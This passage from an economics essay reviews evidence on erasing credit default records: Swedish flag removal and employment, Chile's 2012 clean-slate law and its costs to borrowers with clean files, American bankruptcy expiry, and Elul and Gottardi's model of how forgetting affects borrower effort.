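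Bos and colleagues measured how much better the early defaulters of 2001 did than those of 2000 once their flags had gone. They then subtracted the same difference for people who defaulted late in the year, to allow for anything else that differed between the two years. This isolates the effect of losing the flag about five and a half months sooner on average.

The people in the study had all used a pawnshop at some point, and they had little job security. Only 43 percent were employed for the whole year in the period before their flags were removed, although 79 percent earned some wages. The sample includes only the 15,232 people who had gone 20 months without another arrear, so it leans towards those who had stopped defaulting.

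Losing the flag earlier had these effects:

- The share employed for the whole year rose by 2.8 percentage points in the year of removal.
- The share with any wages rose by 3 points, and the gain was just as large the year after.
- Self-employment fell by 1.4 points, from a base of only 5 percent.
- Annual wages rose by about $480. Bos and colleagues scale this up to roughly $1,000 for a full year less of the flag, or 7 percent of average earnings in the sample.

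The fall in self-employment suggests that many of these people had been working for themselves because nobody would hire them. The gain in the second year came after both groups had lost the flags. Someone who gets a job a few months sooner may still be ahead a year later, so a temporary flag can keep hurting people after it is removed.

These estimates are much less precise than the American ones. The true gain in the share with any wages could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5 points. The two versions of *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* also differ on scale. The journal abstract gives 3 points as the effect of a full extra year of bad credit information, while the working paper gives it as the effect of five and a half months. Two checks still support the basic result. The gain was larger for people whose flags were removed further ahead of schedule, and it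 vanished when the researchers pretended that the reform had happened a year later than it did.

More credit could have helped people find work, for example by letting them pay for a car repair, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Wages rose about four times as much as borrowing did. Their spouses' incomes did not rise noticeably, though they might have if the whole household had been short of credit.

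The effects of erasure seem to depend on how much of the record people could see. A Swedish bank sees how many arrears a person has, but an employer sees only whether there is a flag. After the flag was removed, borrowing rose only for people with more than five arrears, apparently because banks had already been treating milder cases leniently. Employment rose by about 3 percentage points for both groups. Employers could not tell one forgotten bill from ten unpaid loans, so they seem to have held the flag against everyone. This is pooling again, but here the record itself causes it, and the people with the mildest histories lose the most. A more detailed record might have helped them nearly as much as one that expired sooner.

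### Why the two countries differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the Swedish and American results. The low end of the plausible range for Sweden is about twice the largest employment gain consistent with the American data, even though the Swedes' flags were removed only months early, compared with three years for the Americans.

Dobbie and colleagues suggest that a bad mark is a worse sign in Sweden than in America because it is rarer there. They cite surveys from 2007 and 2008 in which under 1 percent of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage, and a similar share on other loans, while 21 percent of American households were late on some debt. According to *Do Credit Markets Watch the Waving Flag of Bankruptcy?*, a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, almost 15 percent of the American population had filed for bankruptcy in the previous 25 years. An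 employer who rejected all of them would turn away many good workers. The argument is plausible, but the Swedish figures leave out unpaid taxes and phone bills, which also trigger a flag, so flags must be more common than the surveys imply.

Employers in the two countries also see different information. Many American firms check credit, 47 percent of them in a survey that Bos and colleagues cite. But a Swedish flag is a plain yes or no at the top of the page, and once it is removed, an employer has no other way to learn of the default. In an earlier draft, Bos and colleagues point out that a background check may still find a deleted American bankruptcy in court records. If so, the American study tested something weaker than real forgetting. That would explain why it found no effect on jobs even if employers did care about bankruptcies, though this explanation fits poorly with how late in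 hiring most of them run credit checks.

The age of the record may matter too. The Swedish flags were three to four years old when they were removed, and the American ones were at least seven. In the 2010 survey, 58 percent of employers said the most influential part of a credit history went back six or seven years or more. For the other four in ten or so, a seven-year-old bankruptcy may already have been too old to matter.

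Dobbie and colleagues studied more recent records in several American states that banned most employers from checking credit. They found no gain in employment among people who had filed for bankruptcy four to six years before a ban. This is evidence against the age of the record being the whole explanation, but it isn't decisive, because most of the bans they studied came during the financial crisis, when employment was collapsing for other reasons.

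The remaining possible explanation is that the two groups of people differed. Before their flags were removed, 87.5 percent of the American filers had wage work, and many were established enough to have a mortgage. The Swedish pawnshop customers had much less to show an employer. Within that group, the gain came entirely from people with 11 years of schooling or less, whose chance of earning wages rose by 4.4 percentage points. Employers don't need the credit file if they can look at a degree or a steady work history, but they may rely on it heavily otherwise.

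This is probably the most convincing explanation, and the American study doesn't rule it out. The researchers split their sample by age, sex and race but not by schooling. If removing the flag raised employment by 3 points for one filer in ten and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.3 points, which is within the range their data allow. Other studies of the state bans offer some support, though Dobbie and colleagues, who review them, are somewhat sceptical of their methods. One found no average gain across neighbourhoods with low credit scores, but employment rose by 2 to 3 percent in those with the very lowest. Another found that unemployed people who had struggled to pay their bills got work 25 percent faster after a ban, while other unemployed people saw no change.

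## Who pays when defaults are hidden from lenders?

Deleting a bankruptcy flag can help a former bankrupt borrow more but still reduce total lending, because lenders who can no longer identify former bankrupts may offer worse terms to people who never went bankrupt. Comparing the two groups can't show whether total lending fell, because the gap between them changes in the same way whether defaulters borrow more or non-defaulters borrow less. Suppose the gap in average borrowing moves by $46 in the defaulters' favour after a deletion. Defaulters may be borrowing $46 more while non-defaulters borrow the same amount as before. Or defaulters may be borrowing $10 more while non-defaulters borrow $36 less, in which case total lending has fallen unless defaulters are a large majority.

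Bad records usually expire a few at a time, so the effect on everyone else is hard to see in the data. But in 2012, Chile hid the defaults of a fifth of its adults from lenders all at once.

### Chile's clean slate

In February 2012 the Chilean Congress passed Law 20,575, which ordered credit bureaus to stop showing defaults recorded up to December 2011 for people whose defaults totaled no more than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the law covered 2.8 million people, 21 percent of all adults and 84 percent of bank borrowers in default. Press reports presented it as relief for people left in financial trouble by the February 2010 earthquake, but the researchers found no overall rise in defaults after the earthquake.

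The Chilean law was far blunter than China's later repair of small debts, which required people to repay first. It covered people still in default, and some of the records it hid were only two months old.

Chilean banks must report their customers' debts and defaults to the banking regulator, which shares them with other banks. The law did not change this, but banks could no longer see defaults elsewhere, such as unpaid department store cards, bounced cheques and utility bills. Liberman and colleagues estimate that the law hid from banks about 15 percent of the defaulted debt of the people it covered. Department stores, which are major lenders in Chile, lost more information because the credit bureaus had been their only source on defaults.

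### Finding the winners and losers

Liberman and colleagues had records on every bank borrower in Chile, 5.6 million people in all, together with the bureau defaults that lenders could no longer see. The data came from Sinacofi, a credit bureau that serves only banks. (One of the four researchers works for the banking association that owns Sinacofi, and banks have an obvious interest in keeping access to data.)

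They used the records to estimate how risky a bank would consider each borrower before and after the deletion. For each borrower, they predicted the chance of a new bank default within six months, once with the bureau's default records and once without them. They made these predictions with a random forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees and averages their predictions. Each tree groups borrowers by characteristics such as recent borrowing and available credit, much as a bank might, and calculates how often each group defaults.

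Suppose two women have similar small bank loans, and one of them also has an unpaid department store bill. With the bureau's records, the predicted risk of default might be 4 percent for the woman with the clean file and 10 percent for the other. Without those records, it might be 5 percent for both. The deletion then raises the first woman's predicted risk by a quarter and halves the second's. Liberman and colleagues call this percentage change a borrower's exposure to the policy.

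The researchers classed people as likely losers if their predicted risk rose by at least 15 percent and as likely winners if it fell by at least 15 percent. About a third of borrowers fell in between. Nearly half of this middle group also had defaults on file, but their bank records already showed how risky they were. The researchers then compared changes in borrowing by the winners and losers with changes in the middle group. Borrowing by all three groups had moved in parallel in the year before the law.

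| | Predicted risk fell | Predicted risk rose |
|---|---|---|
| People | 608,000 | 2.1 million |
| Share with a default at the bureau | 99% | 1% |
| Average change in predicted risk | –29% | +22% |
| New borrowing per person in six months, before the law | 141,000 pesos | 215,000 pesos |
| Change in new borrowing | +11.8% | –6.4% |
| Total change over six months | +10 billion pesos | –30 billion pesos |

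The winners gained more per person, but there were more than three losers for every winner, and the losers had been borrowing more to begin with. Total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5 percent, or about $40 million in six months. A simple comparison of defaulters with non-defaulters would not have shown this fall, since borrowing by defaulters rose by 46 percent relative to non-defaulters. In an October 2019 draft, Liberman and colleagues add that the fall rules out the possibility that banks had a fixed amount to lend and just moved it from one group to the other.

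All this assumes that the law did not affect borrowing by the middle group. To check, the researchers compared people whose defaults came to just under 2.5 million pesos with people just over that limit, whose records stayed visible to lenders. Hiding the record made no difference to borrowing within the middle group, but greatly increased it among the predicted winners. A second check compared the middle group's borrowing with the same months a year earlier and found a fall after the law. That comparison is less reliable, because borrowing was already growing faster than in the earlier year before the deletion. If the fall was real, the true decline in lending was larger than 3.5 percent.

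Interest rates also changed as expected under pooling. The median rate on small consumer loans rose from 26 percent to just over 31 percent after the deletion and reached almost 35 percent by the fourth quarter. Rates on large loans did not change. The initial rise in the small-loan rate was about 20 percent in relative terms, close to the 22 percent rise in the losers' predicted risk.

### Paying for people like yourself

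The people who lost most were much like the people who gained most. Only about 25 percent of borrowers at either extreme came from the better-off classes, compared with more than 60 percent of those whose predicted risk rose slightly, and few at either extreme had a mortgage. The deletion did little harm to a well-paid borrower with a long banking history, because she can show in other ways that she is a good risk. A poor borrower with a short history may have only a clean record to recommend her, and after February 2012 everyone with small debts appeared to have one. Among the losers, borrowing fell by 9.2 percent for people of lower socioeconomic status and by 6.1 percent for the better off.

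Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, drew a general lesson in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* (2019): "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help." The article cites a similar finding by Agan and Starr on American hiring. After some states barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, employers became less likely to call applicants with African American–sounding names. Employers who could no longer see individual records seem to have relied on a crude guess about the racial group instead.

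On average, the law moved credit towards poorer Chileans, since about 71 percent of the winners were of lower status, compared with half of the losers. It is therefore a little too strong to say that the law "hurt" poor Chileans as a whole, but much of the credit came from other poor people who had paid their bills.

The law was a one-off, and bureaus went on recording new defaults. Three years later the number of people with a recorded default had nearly returned to its old level and was still rising, partly because many of those whose records had vanished defaulted again. Some of them may have become less careful about repaying because Congress had passed a similar law in 2002 and might do so again. But people with a history of default would probably have defaulted more often than others anyway, so the rebound alone is weak evidence of moral hazard.

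### Were the lost loans worth more than the new ones?

A country can be better off even when borrowing falls. Economists judge a loan by its surplus, which is its value to the borrower minus the cost of providing it. If a loan costs $100 to provide, it adds $20 of surplus when it is worth $120 to the borrower and loses $10 when it is worth $90. Chile could have gained overall if the loans that disappeared were barely worth making and the new ones were very valuable.

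Liberman and colleagues tested this by treating the winners and losers as two separate markets that the law merged into one. They had no interest rates for individual borrowers, so they assumed that competition makes lenders charge each group its average cost. They used the chance of default as a measure of that cost. This meant they could treat the change in predicted risk as a change in price, and use the change in borrowing to estimate how strongly people respond to it. They modelled demand and costs as straight lines.

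Their model also includes adverse selection within each group. When the price falls, safer borrowers join, so the next borrower costs less to lend to than the average borrower. Because the price reflects the average, some people go without a loan that would have been worth making. Some surplus was therefore lost even before the law, and the question is whether pooling increased that loss.

In the clean group, the cost lenders had to cover rose from 2.9 to 3.5 percent of the loan, and the lost surplus roughly doubled. Among the defaulters, the price fell from 6.9 to 3.5 percent, and the lost surplus shrank by 73 percent. They went from borrowing too little to borrowing slightly too much. Across both groups, the lost surplus grew by 66 percent.

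The increase looks large because the starting figure was small. The extra loss was 279 million pesos over six months, or about $560,000. By the same estimates, the defaulters' price of borrowing fell by 3.4 percentage points. On average borrowing of about 127,000 pesos, that saved them some 4,300 pesos each, or 2.6 billion pesos for the whole group. So about 11 centavos of surplus were lost for every peso the defaulters gained.

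These figures are much less certain than the fall in borrowing. The model depends on how each group's default rate changes as people enter or leave the market, and the estimated changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The assumption that lenders charge only their costs is also hard to reconcile with a median rate of 26 percent, even allowing for funding and overheads. When Liberman and colleagues added an equal markup for both groups, the loss grew in pesos. However, the law's gains and losses balanced if lenders marked up loans by 50 percent for the clean group and 100 percent for the defaulters, because the defaulters then valued the extra credit more. Such a gap is possible because fewer lenders compete for people with a default on file.

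The calculation also leaves out benefits outside the credit market, such as the jobs that Swedes gained when their flags disappeared. It gives no value to the insurance that a clean slate offers, although people who have never defaulted might pay something to know that one bad year will not shut them out. Liberman and colleagues describe their estimate as the cost of providing such benefits, so it does not show whether the benefits are worth that cost.

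### Three cents on the dollar

Hiding bankruptcy flags in the United States looks much more worthwhile. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* that it moves a lot of money to former bankrupts and wastes very little. An invented example shows why.

Suppose it costs a lender $100 to lend $1,000 to a former bankrupt for a year, counting the risk of default. While flags are visible, the lender charges $100, and 100 former bankrupts borrow. When the flags disappear, the charge falls to $90, and 110 former bankrupts borrow. The original 100 save $10 each, or $1,000 in all. The ten newcomers value the loan at between $90 and $100, since they would otherwise have borrowed before, so they gain about $5 each, or $50 in all. Former bankrupts are $1,050 better off, but the lender loses $10 on each of the 110 loans and has to collect $1,100 from other customers.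 The $50 difference is a net loss, because ten loans that cost $100 each went to people who valued them at only about $95.

The table shows what happens if the charge falls further and each extra $10 brings in ten more borrowers.

| Cut in the charge | Loans | Former bankrupts gain | Other customers pay | Waste | Waste per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 110 | $1,050 | $1,100 | $50 | 5 cents |
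| $20 | 120 | $2,200 | $2,400 | $200 | 9 cents |
| $50 | 150 | $6,250 | $7,500 | $1,250 | 20 cents |

Doubling the price cut roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the waste. Most of the gain is a saving on loans that people would have taken anyway, so it grows in proportion to the cut. The waste depends on the number of extra loans and on how far each loan's value falls short of its cost, and a bigger cut increases both. On a graph, the gain is a trapezoid and the waste is a small triangle at its end, whose area is half the price change times the change in lending.

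Charging the other customers also creates some waste, but not much if there are plenty of them. If 1,000 people share the $1,100, each pays $1.10 more. Perhaps eleven of them then decide not to borrow. Before the increase, their loans were worth on average about 55 cents more to them than they cost, so another $6 is lost. With only 100 people, each would pay $11 more, and the waste would be about ten times as large.

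Jansen and colleagues measured the actual effects using car loans in the files of TransUnion, the third national bureau. They followed 865,499 people for about six months before and after their flags were removed. Credit scores rose by 17 points, and the interest rate on a new car loan fell by 0.226 percentage points from an average of 9.02 percent. New car borrowing rose by about $18 a month per person, an average that includes the large majority who took out no loan in a given month.

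This lowers the monthly payment on a five-year loan only slightly, from 2.077 to 2.066 percent of the amount borrowed. Former bankrupts borrowed an average of $3,678 a year for cars before their flags disappeared and about $3,892 afterwards. The trapezoid is therefore worth about 41 cents a month to each of them and the triangle about 1 cent. Over five years, the average gain is $23.75 across all former bankrupts, or $131 among those who buy a car on credit.

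About 800,000 Americans have bankruptcy flags removed from their credit files each year. According to Jansen and colleagues, each year's group gains about $19 million on car loans, while other borrowers pay $19.6 million. The difference of $598,385 is waste, about 3 cents for every dollar gained. People who have never gone bankrupt pay about $2.90 each over five years. Each pays so little because they outnumber former bankrupts by more than eight to one, so nearly all the waste comes from lending too much to former bankrupts.

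The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Their estimates of waste are both a little under $600,000, for six months of lending in Chile and for one year's group of expired flags in the United States. Liberman and colleagues compared their estimate with the surplus the market was already losing and got 66 percent, while Jansen and colleagues compared theirs with the amount of money transferred. For each dollar transferred, about 11 cents was wasted in Chile and 3 cents in the United States. That gap would have been much wider if Chileans had responded to prices as strongly as American car buyers did.

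Jansen and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers. Someone who thinks a dollar is worth 10 percent more to a former bankrupt than to other people should accept a deletion that wastes less than 10 cents for each dollar it transfers. By that standard, the American rule is easily acceptable and Chile's law narrowly fails. But the standard only makes sense if the people who gain are needier than the people who pay, and in Chile they often weren't.

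The American estimate rests on some generous assumptions. Jansen and colleagues did not observe the people who pay. They inferred these people's losses by assuming that lenders break even, whereas Liberman and colleagues measured a fall in the losers' borrowing. The basic model also assumes that a group's risk stays the same whatever the price, which rules out adverse selection within groups, though the researchers looked for it in their data and found little. It excludes moral hazard by treating default as outside borrowers' control. Lenders can repossess a car, so an old bankruptcy matters less for a car loan than for a credit card, and the 3 cents may not carry over to other loans.

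### The American purge of 2017

Another American deletion makes it possible to study people who had no records to delete. In July 2017, the three national credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies, mainly civil judgments and tax liens, from credit reports nationwide. The bureaus had agreed to set minimum standards for the personal information in such records and for how often the records were updated, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Says Deleting Public Records Has Little Effect on Credit Scores* (2018).

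In *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, Fulford and Nagypál (2020) studied both people who lost a record and people who never had one. A year later, those who had lost a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6 percent.

Among people without a record, the purge moved credit from some to others. People in parts of the market where records were common lost credit, because a clean file no longer set them apart. Where records were rare, lenders had learned little from a clean file, and people without a record gained credit. Chile showed the same pattern, but the later abstract of *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports no significant change in total credit after this purge. People with low scores gained overall,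 as did people in areas with a large share of African Americans, presumably because the purge removed many of their records.

The simplest explanation for the milder outcome is that these records had added little to what lenders already knew. The CFPB found in 2018 that removing them had little effect on credit scores, whereas the Chilean deletion changed predicted risk by more than a fifth for the average borrower it made worse off. Borrowers with clean records in the affected parts of the market still lost out, which a finding of no significant change doesn't rule out.

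### When a default says little about the borrower

Madeira's *The impact of information laws on consumer credit access*, a working paper from the Central Bank of Chile, compares three laws that each removed information from the country's credit bureau. A 2010 law deleted the records of missed payments for people receiving short-term unemployment benefits, which increased loan access, total credit and welfare. A 2011 law stopped credit scores from counting how often lenders had looked up a borrower, and it had only small effects on welfare. Madeira finds that the broader clean slate of 2012 reduced loan access, total credit and welfare, which agrees with Liberman and colleagues.

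Madeira argues that hiding information can improve welfare if it doesn't encourage much moral hazard. The 2010 law gave borrowers little reason to be careless, because few people would lose a job to have a missed payment deleted. The 2012 law, by contrast, covered almost anyone with moderate debts, whatever the cause.

Moral hazard may not be the full explanation, though, because the 2012 law covered only past defaults. A missed payment during a short spell of unemployment may also be less informative than others, because the person's income recovers when she finds work. In that case lenders lose little by not seeing it, and the 2010 law would have cost little even if borrowers had not changed their behaviour. Both explanations are reasons to prefer the narrower law, and it is hard to tell them apart.

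A default can still be informative when it has an official excuse. Between 2015 and 2024, 68 million Americans had a "disaster flag" on their credit reports, which is supposed to protect people's access to credit after a flood or hurricane. *Credit Reporting Relief from Natural Disasters* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) finds that missed payments with the flag signal slightly higher risk than those without it, because the people who get one are a riskier subset of those the disaster hit. The flags also did not increase access to credit. This weakens the earthquake argument in Chile, where the law did not require that the earthquake had affected the person.

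### What makes a deletion cheap

Most of the difference depends on how much the hidden record would have changed a lender's assessment of the borrower. Liberman and colleagues simulated a harsher law that would also have hidden defaults at banks. Predictions would have changed by at least 15 percent for 87 percent of borrowers, and total borrowing would have fallen by 42 billion pesos in six months, about twice the fall under the actual law. By contrast, when an American bankruptcy flag disappears after seven or ten years, lenders can already see years of later behaviour, and removing the flag lowers the rate on a car loan by only about a fortieth.

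The waiting period therefore has a purpose besides deterrence. The longer a record has been on file, the more a lender can usually learn from what the person has done since, and the less other borrowers have to pay when the record is removed. This is only a tendency, as Dobbie and colleagues' finding on mortgages shows. Still, a law that hides two-month-old defaults along with old ones loses this advantage.

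Staggered expiry is also gentler than an amnesty because more people share the cost. The flags that expire each year in the United States belong to a small group of borrowers, and a much larger group bears the cost. Chile's law hid defaults for nearly a third of the bank borrowers in the study all at once, which left far fewer borrowers with clean records to bear the cost, many of them poor.

Deleting information can hurt some borrowers even if total lending stays the same. Liberman and colleagues also simulated a rule that would stop Chilean banks from using a borrower's sex to predict risk. Predicted risk would barely change for 87 percent of people, and total borrowing would stay about the same. But 98 percent of those whose predicted risk rose noticeably would be women, and their borrowing would fall by about 7 percent. Banks could no longer use sex to distinguish women with good repayment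 prospects from riskier men.

A government can find out much of this in advance. Liberman and colleagues suggest predicting defaults with and without the information and checking whose predictions get worse. Their main predictions for Chile used data from December 2009 and the months just after it, so Congress could have identified the likely losers well before it voted.

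## Does forgetting make people default more, and can it still be worth it?

The oldest objection to expiry is that a shorter record is a weaker punishment, so people may try less hard to avoid defaulting. The American cost estimate was based on the assumption that this doesn't happen, and the rebound in Chilean defaults was weak evidence that it does. The best direct test comes from Sweden.

### A shorter flag in Sweden

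In *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, Bos and Nakamura (2014) studied a 2003 Swedish reform that cut the average time a bad record stayed on file from about three and a half years to exactly three. They had the credit files of 15,683 randomly chosen people for every second month from 2000 to late 2005. They also had the files of 132,358 pawnshop customers, who were much riskier borrowers.

Banks probably became slightly choosier after the government announced the change in March 2003. A Swedish credit score is an estimated chance of default, so a lower score is better. The average score of people applying for loans hardly moved after the announcement, but the average score of those who got one improved. In the second-riskiest fifth of borrowers, the estimated risk fell by 0.11 percentage points from 2.34 percent. In the riskiest fifth, it fell from 14.3 to about 12.1 percent, but most of that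 drop disappears when Bos and Nakamura follow the same people over time.

To see how borrowers reacted, the study compared people who defaulted in the first eight months of 2000, and had the longer flag, with people who defaulted in the same months of 2001 and had the shorter one. In the two years after removal, the 2,584 pawnshop customers with the shorter flag defaulted again at a rate about 15 percent higher than the 2,035 with the longer one. The random sample had only 150 and 113 people in these groups, so its estimate is consistent with anything from a third fewer defaults to three-quarters more.

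Both groups faced the same three-year rule once their flags had gone, so fully informed people should have behaved alike. Bos and Nakamura suggest that people learn how long the punishment lasts by going through it, and that those who had waited longer expected to wait longer next time. Another possibility they mention is selection. People in the longer group had to go up to several extra months without a new default before their files were clear, and a longer wait excludes more of those who are about to default again. That would make the longer group look more careful even if the flag's length had no effect on anyone's effort. Extra borrowing is unlikely to explain the difference, because credit limits grew by about 7,900 kronor (roughly $1,000) less in the group with the shorter flag.

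Total defaults did not rise. In the random sample, the share of people who got a new default in any two-month period fell from about 2.7 to 2.3 percent. The share with a default on file dropped to a new low and stayed there, and unsecured lending to households kept growing. These figures compare the whole country before and after the reform, with no unaffected group for comparison, and lending was already growing fast. They make a large rise in new defaults unlikely, but they don't show that the reform increased lending or made people more careful.

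An earlier version, *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (2012), adds that fewer than 27 percent of people defaulted again within two years of losing their flags, under either the old rule or the new one. Bos and Nakamura could not rule out that the shorter period was better. They could not weigh extra defaults by some people against extra credit for others from their data alone, because that requires a theory of why people default and what a loan to them is worth.

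### Why one recorded failure ends a borrower's credit

In Elul and Gottardi's model, entrepreneurs need a new loan every period. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed and repay. Risky ones can fail however hard they work, but they fail less often if they make an effort, which is a burden to them. Only the entrepreneur knows which type she is and whether she made an effort. Lenders compete until they just break even, and each lives for a single period, so none builds a long relationship with a borrower. They rely on a credit bureau, which erases each failure with probability q and leaves the file as if the loan had never happened. A higher q corresponds to a shorter retention period.

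In an invented example, a project needs a $1,000 loan and earns $3,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A risky entrepreneur succeeds half the time if she works hard and 30 percent of the time if she doesn't. Hard work costs her $220, and after each year she has a 50 percent chance of leaving business for good. On average, a loan to her gains $280 if she works hard (half of $3,000, less the $1,000 and the $220) and loses $100 if she doesn't.

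Suppose she fails and the bureau records it. Safe entrepreneurs never fail, so every lender now knows she is risky. Even if lenders expected her to work hard, they would have to ask for $2,000 back, since she would repay only half the time. That would leave her $1,000 from a successful project. Hard work raises her chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth $200 to her, but it costs her $220, so she wouldn't do it. Lenders would then need $3,333 to break even, which is more than the project can earn, so nobody lends to her.

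The prospect of future loans doesn't give her a reason to work. Lenders already know her type, and no number of successes will change their minds, so she can't improve her reputation by working. She stays out of the market for good, even though a loan would have been worth making if she could have committed to working. The court's discharge doesn't help, because her old debt isn't what keeps her out.

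### What erasing a failure does to effort

If the bureau erases the failure, she looks like anyone else with a clean file. If half of those people are safe, lenders expect three-quarters of them to repay and ask for $1,333. She now keeps $1,667 from a success, so hard work is worth $333 to her on this loan alone. She also has future credit to protect. Both changes give her more reason to work hard after a failure, and the safe borrowers pay for them through a higher interest rate.

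The cost comes earlier, before anyone has failed. A risky entrepreneur with a clean file works hard if

c ≤ (πₕ − πₗ) × [R − r + β(V⁺ − qV)]

The cost of effort is c, πₕ and πₗ are her chances of success with and without it, R is what a successful project earns, and r is what she must repay. V is the value to her of a clean file today, V⁺ is its value after one more success, and β is the weight she gives to the next period (0.5 in the example). A recorded failure leaves her with nothing, while an erased one leaves her with V. More forgetting therefore makes failure less harmful to her, which is why the term qV reduces her incentive to make an effort.

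The effect is clearest when safe entrepreneurs are so rare that everyone must repay about $2,000. If the bureau records every failure, a clean file is worth $373 to a risky entrepreneur. Given her 50 percent chance of still being in business, a failure costs her $187 in lost future credit, on top of the $1,000 she would have kept. Hard work is then worth 20 percent of $1,187, or $237, so she works hard. If the bureau erases half of all failures, the future cost of failing drops to $112 and hard work is worth $222, which is barely enough. If it erases them all, hard work is worth only $200, so she stops, lenders can't break even, and the market closes. The bureau can erase up to about 56 percent of failures in this market before risky entrepreneurs stop working hard.

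### When forgetting raises welfare and when it lowers it

Elul and Gottardi measure welfare by total surplus, counting the cost of effort as well as the money lent. The table compares the $220 case with one where hard work costs $480. The totals are averages for one risky entrepreneur over her whole time in business.

| | Effort costs $220 | Effort costs $480 |
|---|---|---|
| Does she work hard? | Yes | No |
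| Surplus from each loan | $280 | –$100 |
| Loans she gets if the bureau erases no failures | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Loans she gets if it erases half | 1.60 | 1.48 |
| Total surplus if it erases none | $373 | –$118 |
| Total surplus if it erases half | $448 | –$148 |

Forgetting keeps risky entrepreneurs in business longer whether effort costs them $220 or $480. At $220, they use the extra loans well, and erasing half of all failures raises the surplus by a fifth. At $480, each extra loan wastes $100. Hard work would still be worthwhile for society, by $20 a loan, but the entrepreneurs don't do it because they would gain at most $471 from it, even on the best terms any lender could offer. Lenders still lend to them only because safe borrowers with the same clean files cover the losses. A bureau that records every failure at least gets them out of the market sooner.

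The same pattern holds in general. Some forgetting always raises welfare if c is below (πₕ − πₗ)(R − 1/πₕ)/(1 − βπₗ), which is $235 with these numbers. No forgetting is best if c is at least (πₕ − πₗ)(R − 1)/(1 − βπₗ), or $471. Between the two, whether forgetting helps depends largely on how many borrowers are safe. More safe borrowers lower the interest rate for everyone with a clean file, so a risky borrower with a clean file keeps more of what she earns and has more reason to work.

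With enough safe borrowers, the low rate alone can sustain effort, and the best policy is to erase every failure. In the example, this requires about 7 percent of new entrepreneurs to be safe when effort costs $220, and 40 percent when it costs $300. Elul and Gottardi call the conditions for complete forgetting "rather extreme", though they are met fairly easily with the invented numbers used here.

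The paper's numerical example falls in the middle range. Effort costs $150 on a $1,000 loan and raises the chance of success from 33 to 43 percent. If 5 percent of new entrepreneurs are safe, the best policy erases 63.5 percent of failures. Risky entrepreneurs make no effort on their first loan or two, then start making an effort once a few successes have lowered their interest rate. Forgetting delays that change, but it protects those who have already made it from the consequences of a failure. If safe entrepreneurs also fail 5 percent of the time, the best share to erase rises to 69 percent, because forgetting protects some of them too.

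Real laws erase defaults after a set time rather than at random. Elul and Gottardi note that, for incentives, deletion after τ periods works like setting q, the probability of erasing a failure, equal to β^τ, where β is the discount factor. In their example β is 0.95, so erasing 63.5 percent of failures corresponds to a wait of about nine periods. If a period is a year, that is close to the American limits, but only by coincidence, because they chose the numbers to illustrate the theory.

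One of the two main conditions looks plausible for American credit cards. Elul and Gottardi infer from the default rates of people in their early twenties with no previous card that roughly half of new borrowers are safe. They have no comparable estimate of the cost of effort, which matters just as much to the answer.

### How far the model can be trusted

The case for forgetting depends heavily on the possibility that borrowers default through bad luck. If hard work guaranteed success, every default would mean the borrower had slacked, and Elul and Gottardi show that forgetting would never help. It helps because a recorded failure also shuts out people who tried. A register that recorded whether a default came from bad luck or lack of effort would remove much of the problem, but the lenders in the model see only whether the borrower repaid.

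The model also gives safe borrowers no choice about effort. Pooling makes them pay a higher rate, which would reduce their effort if it depended on keeping most of what they earn. Elul and Gottardi acknowledge that the benefits of forgetting would be less clear in such a market. The assumption of fixed effort is probably the one most open to challenge, because most real borrowers have some control over whether they default.

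The Swedish results fit the theory, but it would be hard for them not to. When forgetting is worthwhile, the model predicts tighter lending, weaker effort by some borrowers and more credit overall. Elul and Gottardi cite the Swedish study as finding more defaults overall, but its July 2014 version found slightly fewer. Bos and Nakamura explain that the model allows for fewer defaults too, because a clean record can become valuable enough to outweigh the lighter punishment. Since the theory is compatible with defaults rising or falling, either result supports it only mildly.

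Comparisons between countries add little evidence. Countries that erase defaults tend to have more private credit relative to the size of their economies than countries that report them forever. But at most eleven of the countries compared had no time limit on reporting defaults, and those countries may differ from the rest in many other ways.

Losing access to credit is the only punishment in the model. In Sweden, a flag also hurt people's employment, which makes default more frightening than losing credit alone would. Bos and Liberman note in *The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information* that this may encourage people to repay and help sustain unsecured lending, but may also make things worse for vulnerable households that have just had a bad shock. Removing the flag sooner weakens both effects.

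### Why lenders won't forget unless someone makes them

Even where forgetting makes the whole market better off, no lender gains by doing it alone. Suppose half the people with clean files are safe and everyone owes $1,333 on a $1,000 loan. A lender who overlooked a recorded failure would be offering those terms to someone who repays at most half the time, so it would get back at most $667 on average. The borrower would benefit, and so would society if the project was worth doing, but the lender would have no way to collect a share of those benefits.

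A lender that ignored past failures on its own couldn't recover the resulting loss from its safer customers, because rivals that still read the records would undercut it. For Elul and Gottardi, the rule therefore has to bind the credit bureau. Once the bureau erases the failure for everybody, no lender can use it to lure away the best borrowers, and the interest rate charged to borrowers with clean files covers the loss.

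Instead of erasing records, lenders could adopt a convention, such as shutting borrowers out only after two failures. This is fragile because present and future lenders would all have to keep to it. It also helps the borrower less than forgetting does, because her first failure stays on file. She pays the high rate of someone known to be risky, and has less reason to work than if she were pooled with borrowers who have clean records. In the middle range of effort costs, lenders would lose money on her even if another failure would shut her out permanently.

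A rule that makes the credit bureau delete bad records doesn't erase lenders' own files. Elul and Gottardi warn that, when lenders operate for more than one period, these files could give a borrower's old lenders market power and make a real fresh start harder.

### Do repeated amnesties teach people to wait?

So far the rule has been fixed and known to borrowers in advance. A surprise amnesty can't weaken the effort borrowers made before it. But if amnesties recur often enough, borrowers will expect some chance that a default will be erased, which is what q measures. Some forgetting can still be worthwhile, but a government that calls every amnesty exceptional will keep failing to account for the effort it discourages.

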